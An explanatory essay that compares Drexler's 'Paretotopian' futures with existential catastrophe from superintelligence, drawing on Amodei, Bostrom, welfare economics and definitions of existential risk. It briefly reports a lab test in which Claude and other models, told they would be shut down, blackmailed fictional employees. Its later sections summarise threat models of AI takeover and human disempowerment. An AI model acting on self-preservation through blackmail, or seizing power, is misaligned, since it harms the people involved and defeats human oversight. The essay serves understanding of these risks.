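# Paretotopian and catastrophic futures: how the outcomes of superintelligence are compared

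## Superintelligence and the people who compare its outcomes

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Some people expect it to end most disease and poverty soon after it arrives, others expect it to end humanity, and a fair number think it could do either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is in the last group. In a May 2026 Oxford lecture, which appears in his *Import AI 458* (2026), he granted that there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone on the planet. He also called building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance itself.

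Anyone who believes superintelligence could lead to either a very good future or a catastrophe has to compare the two. The engineer Eric Drexler named the hopeful outcome Paretotopia, an attainable future in which almost everyone is much better off than today and almost no one is worse off. The opposite outcome is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

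### Two futures by one author

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about both good and catastrophic outcomes. He published the hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, first, in 2024. In it, he considers what the world might look like 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives if everything goes right. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Whether such a system already counts as superintelligence depends on how much smarter it is than a Nobel Prize winner.

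In his forecast for medicine, Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives perhaps more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei infers that talented researchers are scarce, and that AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. Because cells take time to grow and experiments have to be done in sequence, he doubts that a century of progress could happen in a single year, but he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He expects the results to include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the end of most cancer, cures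 for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He is less sure about poverty. He calls growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world a "dream scenario" and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from the $2,000 per person that he gives for the region, that growth would produce about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, against roughly $13,000 in China now, so the arithmetic supports only the ten-year end of his range. He is even less hopeful about peace and democracy, and sees no strong reason why AI should favour them.

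The companion essay appeared on January 26, 2026, a date that comes from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI and asks the reader to play national security adviser on the day when 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world. Five things should worry the adviser:

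- The geniuses may have hostile goals of their own.
- They may obey anyone, including a terrorist who wants a plague.
- A dictator or a company may use them to seize power over everyone else.
- They may take part peacefully in the economy and still cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.
- The sheer speed of change may bring dangers that nobody has foreseen.

Reducing one danger can increase another. Building AI slowly and carefully lowers the first risk, but Amodei argues that it also gives authoritarian states time to catch up, and that the tools democracies would use against those states could also be used for tyranny at home. He calls humanity's odds "good" without giving a number, and ends by describing a choice between a beautiful society and "slavery and destruction".

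The essays describe good and catastrophic outcomes without weighing one against the other. In the first, Amodei assumes that people have dealt with the risks. In the second, he treats the decision to build as more or less settled because he regards stopping as "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argues, others would go ahead nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. If he is right, the only remaining choice is how carefully to proceed. He also runs a company that sells the technology, and he concedes in the earlier essay that AI companies praising its benefits can look like propagandists.

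### Where AI stands in December 2026

Progress in AI during 2026 has made the comparison a practical matter. In January, Amodei said AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He also cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

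AI also does a growing part of the work of building AI. Clark reported that by May, Claude was writing most of the code inside Anthropic, and some of his colleagues had stopped writing any themselves. He thought an AI system might be able to develop its own successor within two years. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, since each generation of AI would help build the next one faster. Companies are now making decisions that philosophers used to discuss as thought experiments, though none of this amounts to superintelligence and Clark's two-year estimate is one insider's guess.

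### The concepts behind the comparison

Much depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of data and then examine how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Amodei likens this to growing something more than building it. The model's behaviour can surprise them. In one laboratory test, Anthropic's researchers told Claude that it was going to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good future, because an AI system that does what a dictator intends is also aligned.

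People often state their fears as a p(doom), the probability they give to an AI-caused catastrophe. The number means little until the speaker says which catastrophe, by what date and on what condition. In his calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats doom as the death of everyone, given that someone launches superintelligence at a particular time. Amodei's "slavery and destruction" also includes futures where people survive without freedom. Someone who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence this century can consistently give a tiny probability of doom by 2100 and a very high one if somebody does build it.

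To set a probability of disaster against a probability of great benefit, most of these writers use expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add the results. Take a patient who will live one more year without an operation. The operation kills one patient in five on the table and gives the rest ten more years. Its expected value is

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 years,

against one year for doing nothing. By this measure the operation stays worthwhile until the risk of death reaches 90 percent, at which point the expected gain has shrunk to the single year that the patient would have had anyway. Bostrom likens the launch of superintelligence to just such an operation, on a patient whose condition will otherwise prove fatal. The example also shows why people distrust the method. Make the prize large enough and it will approve almost any risk.

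One reason for caution is that the second million dollars usually does less for a person than the first, which economists call diminishing returns. A common way to model this is logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Suppose someone with $100,000 can bet on a coin toss that multiplies the sum by four on heads and divides it by four on tails. The expected holding is $212,500, so a person with linear preferences, who values every dollar equally, takes the bet. Under logarithmic utility, heads adds the value of two doublings and tails removes the same amount, so the bet has no expected benefit.

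Drexler builds his case for cooperation on this assumption. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article in his newsletter AI Prospects, he notes that a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 then counts for as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He also points out that the model fails here, since most people with $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. A strict logarithm is also a problem when death is among the outcomes. It falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so total loss is infinitely bad and no risk of it is acceptable, however small. The formula therefore suits questions about how survivors divide wealth. For gambles with people's lives, Bostrom uses a gentler curve, applied to years of life.

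The remaining choice is whose good to count. A person-affecting view, as the term is used in this debate, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. The two views can lead to opposite judgments of the same policy. About 62 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could have saved most of them, a year's delay is a terrible loss on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view those deaths still matter, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so a long delay can be justified if it makes extinction even slightly less likely. Either view can also be just one part of a person's ethics. One reply in the forum discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the person-affecting view as "a component in a more plausible complex view", worth studying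 separately before combining it with others.

### How the debate took shape

The impersonal view came first, and Bostrom did much to establish it. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The term refers to an early policy idea, that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A year later, Bostrom argued that if future people count, even very long delays to technology could be justified if they lowered existential risk. By 2013, he valued reducing that risk by one millionth of one percentage point at no less than 100 million human lives.

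Drexler came to the subject from engineering and is best known for his early work on nanotechnology. He mentions in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, he asked what would happen to rivalry between powers if AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold. He conceded that no serious policymaker could discuss such a prospect at the time, but he planned to have the ideas ready for when reality gave policymakers "a hard shove". He set out the argument again in *Paretotopian goal alignment* (August 13, 2024). By June 2025, in AI Prospects' *Rethinking Our Options*, he was presenting a series of articles as an attempt to bring seemingly opposed interests together.

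William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) opened a series by philosophers and researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. MacAskill and his colleagues think that a future can escape catastrophe and still fall far short of the best that humanity could achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who now leads it, had a more immediate worry, which they stated in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

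Amodei's essay on the risks and Bostrom's paper on timing then appeared within weeks of each other. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) announced Bostrom's paper as new in February. Bostrom now asked what would be best for people already alive, left the impersonal analysis for later work, and found that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström answered both men in *Full speed ahead!* He was appalled, though he counts each of them among the strongest influences on AI or on his own thinking about it. He charges Bostrom with leaving out what people actually want, including what they want for later generations, and Amodei with dismissing arguments about dangerous AI by appealing to his own experience of building it.

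### What the advocates advocate

Most of the people who compare these outcomes would build superintelligence under some conditions, so they do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents. For many settings of his model, Bostrom would develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei would deny authoritarian states the chips they need and use the few years gained to build more carefully. Clark thinks slowing down would probably be good if the whole world could do it together, but he carries on because he sees no such agreement. Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population first, not a blanket prohibition, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

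Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Yet Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay, and that they propose breeding a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through it. A footnote in a 2024 report from their institute, MIRI, supports his reading. As quoted in a hostile Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the footnote calls never building smarter-than-human systems "tragic" and adds that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". This is weaker evidence than a statement signed by the two men. They also write in their later book that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence, but they present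 this as an option and don't retract the hope expressed in the footnote.

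## What a Paretotopia is

The word "Paretotopia" combines "utopia" with the name of Vilfredo Pareto, an economist who studied changes that help some people and harm no one. In his 2018 talk, Drexler defined Paretotopian futures as those that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer. In AI Prospects in 2024, he defined them more fully as accessible futures that a wide range of actors today would strongly prefer, in which almost everyone is better off than in the current state and almost no one is worse off.

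He needs the "almost" because a strict rule would give every person on Earth a veto, but he sets no limit on the exceptions. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, and it matters a great deal whether they are scattered individuals who dislike change or the entire population of one country.

"Strongly" excludes futures in which people would barely notice the gain. On the diagram in the talk, the region that Drexler labels Paretotopia contains only outcomes in which all parties gain a lot. The size of the gain also matters in practice, because a government that expects only a small gain from a bargain may decide it isn't worth the risk that the other side will cheat.

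A future is accessible if people can get there from here, which requires more than physical possibility. Drexler distinguishes between realistic technologies, which physics and engineering allow, and credible ones, which serious people are willing to discuss. In 2018 he thought the two sets did not overlap. He considered energy on the scale of the solar system realistic but not credible, so he suggested that planners start with very cheap solar power, which raises many of the same questions without sounding like science fiction.

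The definition also treats what people prefer as the same as what is good for them. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Philippe Mongin gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking, although quitting would be better for him on the whole. The gap between preference and welfare could be wider with superintelligence, because people have to rank futures that nobody has lived in.

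Drexler's "actors" include institutions. He wants policies that the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires can all accept, and that also make the rural poor well off. A government may strongly prefer a future in which its citizens never vote, so agreement among governments does not show that their people would be better off.

### The baseline

Whether a future leaves someone better off depends on what it is compared with. Drexler compares it with life today. One could also compare it with the future people would have had without superintelligence, or with the future after a rival has built superintelligence first and won.

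A hypothetical worker earns $20,000 a year. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would raise that to $40,000 in 35 years. If a hostile power wins the race to superintelligence, we assume the worker ends up with $5,000. The table compares two possible futures, both 35 years away, with each baseline.

| Baseline | Income at the baseline | A future that pays $30,000 | A future that pays $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
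| Life today | $20,000 | Better | Worse |
| No superintelligence | $40,000 | Worse | Worse |
| A rival wins | $5,000 | Better | Better |

Today's world is an easier baseline because people can observe it instead of forecasting it. But nobody can choose to keep it for 35 years. An 80-year-old will probably die in that time without great advances in medicine, and a 20-year-old will probably see incomes rise anyway. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence at all should therefore compare it with the future without it.

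The third baseline matters in negotiations between rivals, and it is the easiest to abuse. A country that threatens its neighbour worsens the neighbour's alternative, and can then present almost any settlement as an improvement. Each side also has a different "rival wins" scenario. The side that expects to win will instead compare a shared future with its own victory, and may find sharing less attractive.

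If AI multiplied everyone's resources a thousandfold, as Drexler asks his readers to imagine, the worker would have $20 million a year, more than at any of the three baselines. The choice of baseline would then matter mainly for things that growth doesn't multiply, such as political freedom, social rank and the lives of people who might die during the transition. Drexler concedes in a footnote that whether any realistic future is preferable, as a whole, to the past or present is "in practice a moot point", but he thinks the incentives to cooperate remain either way. This is a reasonable position for a strategist, but it weakens the claim that a Paretotopia is better than today.

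Starting from the present also protects whatever people already have. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, pointed out that an economy has many optimal arrangements, which differ in how they distribute wealth. From a given starting point, society can reach only some of them without making anyone worse off. The baseline therefore includes a dictator's fortune as well as a farmer's savings.

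### Neighbouring ideas

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, as when one person gets an extra dollar at no cost to anyone else. A Paretotopia must bring large gains to nearly everyone but can have a few losers, so neither implies the other. A Paretotopia also doesn't have to be a Pareto optimum, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A Pareto optimum can be terrible. If one person owned everything and valued every bit of it, that would be a Pareto optimum, because any gift to the others would make the owner worse off.

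A Paretotopia is more easily confused with an outcome that passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, traces the test to a dispute over Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which exposed landlords to cheaper foreign grain. Roy Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that this assumption was unnecessary because it was enough that the gainers could more than make up the loss. He treated whether they should actually pay as a separate question.

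Suppose AI brings $1 trillion to the owners of companies and costs workers $100 billion in wages. The owners could repay the workers in full and keep $900 billion, so the change passes the test even if they pay nothing. It would be a Pareto improvement only if they paid. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), Pareto himself argued in an 1894 article that compensation should count only if someone carries it out. When people say that superintelligence will produce enough wealth for everybody, they have usually shown only that the winners could afford to compensate the losers.

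Drexler has in mind many different policies that are compatible with one another, in a stable world that people find attractive. He says his policies are not "about having one pattern on the world", whereas utopias often have one set of institutions for everyone. A monastery and a city of starship builders could both belong to the same Paretotopia, as long as neither threatened the other.

Mark S. Miller originally worked out the key ideas of Paretotopia together with Drexler, according to Duettmann (2024) in *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of a book by Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. The three describe a "Paretotropian" future, with an extra r, and explain the word in a chapter of the earlier edition, Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*. It is modelled on phototropism, the tendency of plants to grow toward light. In their view, civilisation has a similar tendency,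 paretotropism, to move toward worlds that are better for everyone, because people mostly agree to exchanges from which they expect to benefit.

Unlike Drexler, who describes a destination, the three authors describe a direction, and they also care about how people get there. If Alice tells Bob that she will gain more than he will lose and goes ahead without his agreement, the total may rise, but Bob has a reason to fight. He may strike first, and Alice may expect this and try to weaken him before he does. So they reject gains that people impose on one another, and they insist on a right not to cooperate.

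Relying on voluntary steps has two difficulties. First, as the authors acknowledge, groups sometimes can't reach a better world through steps that each leave everyone better off. They hope that new contracts and institutions will help. Drexler has less trouble here because his argument concerns a single large decision, which he explicitly distinguishes from a series of small ones. Second, Alice and Bob can make a deal that harms Carol. The authors reply that most people's activities have no strong connection to one another, which is plausible for buying vegetables but much less so for two companies that agree to build a superintelligence.

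### Hard cases

#### Starships for the rich

Drexler gives an extreme example, which he says he means seriously. With strong AI and enough resources, he says, the world could eliminate poverty and still preserve relative wealth. Billionaires would remain at the top and build starships, while the global poor would remain at the bottom and "only have orbital spacecraft".

This world meets his definition if the spacecraft come with health, safety and the other things people want. It would still be extremely unequal, and the definition contains no standard of fairness beyond what people prefer. People may also object to the inequality. The *Skim the Manual* chapter notes that Bob may reject a deal that benefits him because Alice gains too much. Drexler suggests that people mostly object to the wealth of others because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense. If he is right, the poorest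 would need strong protection against the starship owners to be content with their spacecraft.

#### Rank and power

A person who cares only about being richer than the neighbours keeps the same rank if everyone's wealth is multiplied by the same factor, so a Paretotopia can accommodate that wish. But it can't satisfy neighbours who each want to be the richest, because anyone who moves up in rank moves someone else down.

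Power over other people is harder still. A ruler who enjoys commanding ten million subjects loses something when they become free, however much wealth he gets in return. Drexler describes such preferences as "problematic" and connects them with questions of security. The word "almost" allows for a few losers like this ruler, but he may also command the army, and then the others can't reach the better future unless he agrees or is removed. A strategy that depends on powerful actors preferring the outcome can't dismiss them as too few to matter.

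#### People who don't want a transformed world

Some people want their village and their trade to carry on much as before. Abundance could help them live that way, and the right not to cooperate would protect them. But neither can make their children stay, or make anyone else need a trade that machines do better. Drexler says that deep disruption seems inevitable in any future with great technological capability, and that his argument doesn't address the problems it brings. If only a few people want their lives to stay the same, they are the exceptions that the word "almost" allows for. If a third of humanity does, the future isn't a Paretotopia, even if it raises incomes. Whether anyone may go ahead without their consent is a separate question.

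#### Preferences about how others live

The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty. His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom Econlib calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. Their rankings are:

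- Prude: no one reads, then Prude reads, then Lewd reads.
- Lewd: Prude reads, then Lewd reads, then no one reads.

If each man decides for himself whether to read, then in Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Lewd's choice ranks "Lewd reads" above "no one reads", and Prude's choice ranks "no one reads" above "Prude reads". Together, these choices rank "Lewd reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so respecting both their liberty and their agreement produces a circular ranking.

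More resources don't resolve the men's dispute, because a shortage of copies didn't cause it. With superintelligence, the dispute could be about a drug that ends grief, or about whether a neighbour may marry an artificial companion. The problem also doesn't come only from how people describe their choices. Mapping Ignorance reports a later result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who found that the conflict can still arise when each person is allowed to understand the same events differently.

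There are two obvious solutions, and each has a drawback. One is to count only people's preferences about their own lives, so that Prude is no worse off when Lewd reads. This fits the words "better off" and suits a world of many compatible ways of life, but some people will then strongly dislike a future that, by this measure, does them no harm. The other is to count every preference, which fits the words "strongly preferred" but lets people's disapproval limit other people's freedom.

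#### Animals and digital minds

Drexler refers to today's actors, and he lists governments, institutions and groups of people. Animals, which don't negotiate, are not among them. If everyone became richer and ate ten times as much factory-farmed meat, every human could be better off while vast numbers of animals suffered more. By Drexler's wording, this could still be a Paretotopia, but someone who counts animals as part of "everyone" would have to disagree.

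Digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences of their own, pose a different problem because those not yet built have no present condition to compare with their future. Drexler writes in AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that he takes the welfare of AI models seriously, but he also argues that intelligence is a resource rather than a creature. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann go further and want voluntary cooperation to include non-human intelligences. They would treat the choices of such minds as evidence of what the minds want. This approach has the same weakness as it does for the smoker, and a developer might also train a digital mind to choose whatever suited the developer.

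### Before and after the gamble

A Paretotopia is an outcome, and trying to reach it through superintelligence is a gamble. A gamble can improve everyone's prospects and still turn out badly for everyone. Economists describe people's prospects before a gamble is settled as *ex ante* and the result afterward as *ex post*.

Suppose that building superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of making everyone better off and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Give a person's life as it would otherwise be the value 1, death the value 0 and life after a success the value *v*. The gamble's expected value for that person is

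0.9 × *v* + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9*v*,

which is more than 1 whenever *v* is above about 1.11. If everyone expects success to make life twice as good, the gamble is worth 1.8 to each of them. It is then an *ex ante* Pareto improvement. After the fact, it is a Pareto improvement only if it succeeds. In the other case everyone is dead and no one has gained.

People may not all agree to the gamble, even *ex ante*. A contented person who expects success to make life only 5 percent better would value the gamble at 0.945 times their current life and refuse it. That one refusal would block the project under a strict Pareto rule, but Drexler's looser standard would block it only if many people refused.

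The *ex ante* test also can't distinguish the gamble above from a medical treatment that gives each person an independent 10 percent chance of dying and doubles the value of life for the rest, because each individual faces the same odds and stakes in both. If all 8 billion people took the treatment, about 800 million would die, so the result would almost certainly not be a Pareto improvement, but humanity would survive. With superintelligence, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody dies and a 10 percent chance that everyone does. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths has to appeal to something beyond each person's own prospects to explain why.

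### Spurious unanimity

The example took the 90 percent as given. In reality people disagree about the odds, and may also disagree about what would count as success, yet they can all favour the same gamble. Mongin (1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it, and argues that such agreement gives society no reason to go ahead.

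His example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they see as backward. The rest treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add some convenience and change little else. Everyone votes for the bridge, but whatever happens, one of the two groups will get the outcome it voted to avoid.

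Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, put numbers on a deadlier case. Two gentlemen consider a duel. Each gives a value of 1 to winning, 0 to staying at home and −5 to losing, which means death. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At 85 percent, the duel is worth

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

to each man, slightly better than staying at home, so both want to fight. But their chances of winning can't add up to 170 percent. If they both accepted that the odds were even, the duel would be worth −2 to each. In fact each man needs a chance above five in six, so no single estimate of the odds could make both of them willing.

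Two governments racing to build superintelligence could be in the same position, each favouring the race because it expects to win. Drexler argues in the *Framework* article that no actor can have justified confidence in winning an AI race. If he is right, both sides' choice to race is no evidence that racing is good for either.

Spurious agreement can also arise when everybody fears the same disaster. Suppose Ruth puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 1 percent and expects success to make her life 1.2 times as good as it would otherwise be. Omar puts the chance of death at 60 percent but thinks success would make his life five times as good. With death at 0 as before, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.19 to Ruth and 0.4 × 5 = 2 to Omar. Both values are above 1, so both accept, Ruth because she thinks the gamble is safe and Omar because he thinks the gain would be enormous.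 Yet at Omar's odds and Ruth's stakes, the gamble is worth only 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, and nobody should accept it.

Economists have proposed several changes to the Pareto principle, and they treat Ruth and Omar differently. Mongin considers counting unanimity only when people agree both on which events are more likely and on which outcomes are better. Ruth thinks survival is more likely and Omar thinks death is, so their agreement would not count. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require only that there be some shared set of odds at which everyone would accept. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so an exchange that rests on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken. The duel fails this test, but Ruth and Omar pass because both would accept at a 1 percent risk. That seems too lenient for a decision about extinction, because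 Omar's estimate may be right and Ruth would not agree if she shared it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the odds. They prove that society must then use a weighted combination of people's beliefs and, separately, a weighted combination of their values. Giving Ruth's and Omar's beliefs equal weight puts the risk of death at 30.5 percent, which makes the gamble worth 0.83 to Ruth and 3.48 to Omar. Ruth would now lose, so the gamble is no longer a Pareto improvement. The total still rises from 2 to 4.31, but someone who approves the gamble for that reason is trading Ruth's loss against Omar's gain and can't appeal to their agreement.

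People who agree on the odds can still all be wrong. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 percent. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep its colour secret. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, counting zero as even. If both drew white, each thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other did too, so both say that an even number is unlikely. Only someone who drew white would give this answer, so the observer can work out that two white balls were drawn and that the unanimous judgment is false.

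*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the 2004 condition, which can oblige society to follow a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. Two AI companies could easily be in this situation. Each might have found one flaw that is harmless by itself but disastrous in combination with the other, and so sincerely report that the risk is low. If they shared their findings, both would change their minds.

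## What counts as a catastrophe, and what lies in between

The gambles in the last section could end only with everyone thriving or everyone dying. Many of the futures people expect from superintelligence fit neither description.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His main definition, quoted in Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), was a risk that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he was writing of "premature extinction" and of the potential for "desirable future development". An existential risk is the chance that such an event, called an existential catastrophe, will happen.

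The word "premature" is included because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out however well things go, once the universe becomes too cold and uniform to support anyone.

The definition also refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, not to humans specifically. If people slowly evolved into another species, or left behind conscious AI successors who lived splendidly, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life might be intact. Human extinction is therefore not sufficient for an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, though it could still kill everyone now alive. Some people welcome the prospect of such successors. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote an account of an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google,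 told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. They answer that it matters both whether the humans now alive are killed and what happens afterward. On a person-affecting view, splendid successors would not compensate the people who died.

A catastrophe also doesn't require extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as humans have conserved giant pandas, which survive but have no control over how much bamboo forest is left. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

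The word "permanently" is a problem because almost nothing is certain to last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If humanity escapes, the loss wasn't permanent, yet the takeover was surely the kind of event that "existential catastrophe" was meant to describe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

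Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 1 percent, the figure Greaves uses in a similar case. When the regime takes power, expected value falls from 100 to 1. If the last chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. Greaves uses her case to show that "potential" can't just mean the best future that remains possible. That future is still worth 100 after the takeover, so by that reading humanity would have lost no potential.

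### Extinction by misaligned AI

Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking how AI systems could kill people without hating them. If the systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, describes three ways a takeover could kill people. Once an AI has seized effectively all power, its industrial expansion might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. The AI could also kill people earlier to help it take or keep power. Less probably, training might leave an AI with a specific wish about humans that amounts to killing them.

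Greenblatt doubts that an AI takeover would kill everyone, but he expects it to kill about half of humanity on average. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and deprive it of less than a billionth of the resources it will eventually reach, so even a very weak preference for sparing them could be enough. It might not be enough if the AI is impatient, if several AIs are racing and can't coordinate, or if the AI never acts on such a minor goal. A weak preference also wouldn't protect people during the takeover, when killing them may be useful to the AI.

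Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. Humans care slightly about many odd things, but the two doubt that an AI will pick up a preference from every concept in its training data. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes suggests that a near miss could be an AI that wants crude simulated humans who praise its work around the clock. Greenblatt's figures show that keeping humans alive would take few resources, but not that an AI would want to do so, or that it would want real people rather than simulated ones.

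In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back. He argues that people would die passively as factories spread only if they lost all their power almost instantly.

Killing almost everyone is a borderline case. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, put the death of "all or almost all humans" in a single category. Under Bostrom's definition, killing almost everyone can differ greatly from killing everyone, since a few thousand survivors might rebuild civilisation. If they never did, the outcome would be an unrecoverable collapse in Ord's sense.

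### Takeover with survivors

Some people think humans who had permanently lost power to a superintelligence would live comfortably. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that farm animals suffer as a by-product of being used for meat and eggs. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. If it cared about them even slightly, it could give them a small share of its resources and make life within that share as good as possible.

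Humans would lose nearly everything else. By the essay's estimate, a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. With only a tiny fraction of them, no human could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future, when energy runs low, human civilisation would have to shrink or end.

One commenter objects that the balance is fragile, because AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out and AIs that valued them a little more would share power. Another warns that the survivors wouldn't get to choose how they survived, and might exist only as stored brain scans. The essay's author concedes that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve some kind of human future, but for anyone alive today it would be the same as extinction.

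### Gradual loss of human influence

Humans could also lose control without a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies and governments can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people.

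If AI does the work more cheaply, workers lose their wages and have less to spend as customers. Firms that insist on human managers lose to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, and the companies earning those profits can pay to lobby against any law that would protect human jobs. None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their developers' intentions won't be enough.

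Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer through investments or state payments, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford some necessities, though entertainment and pleasant drugs might still be cheap.

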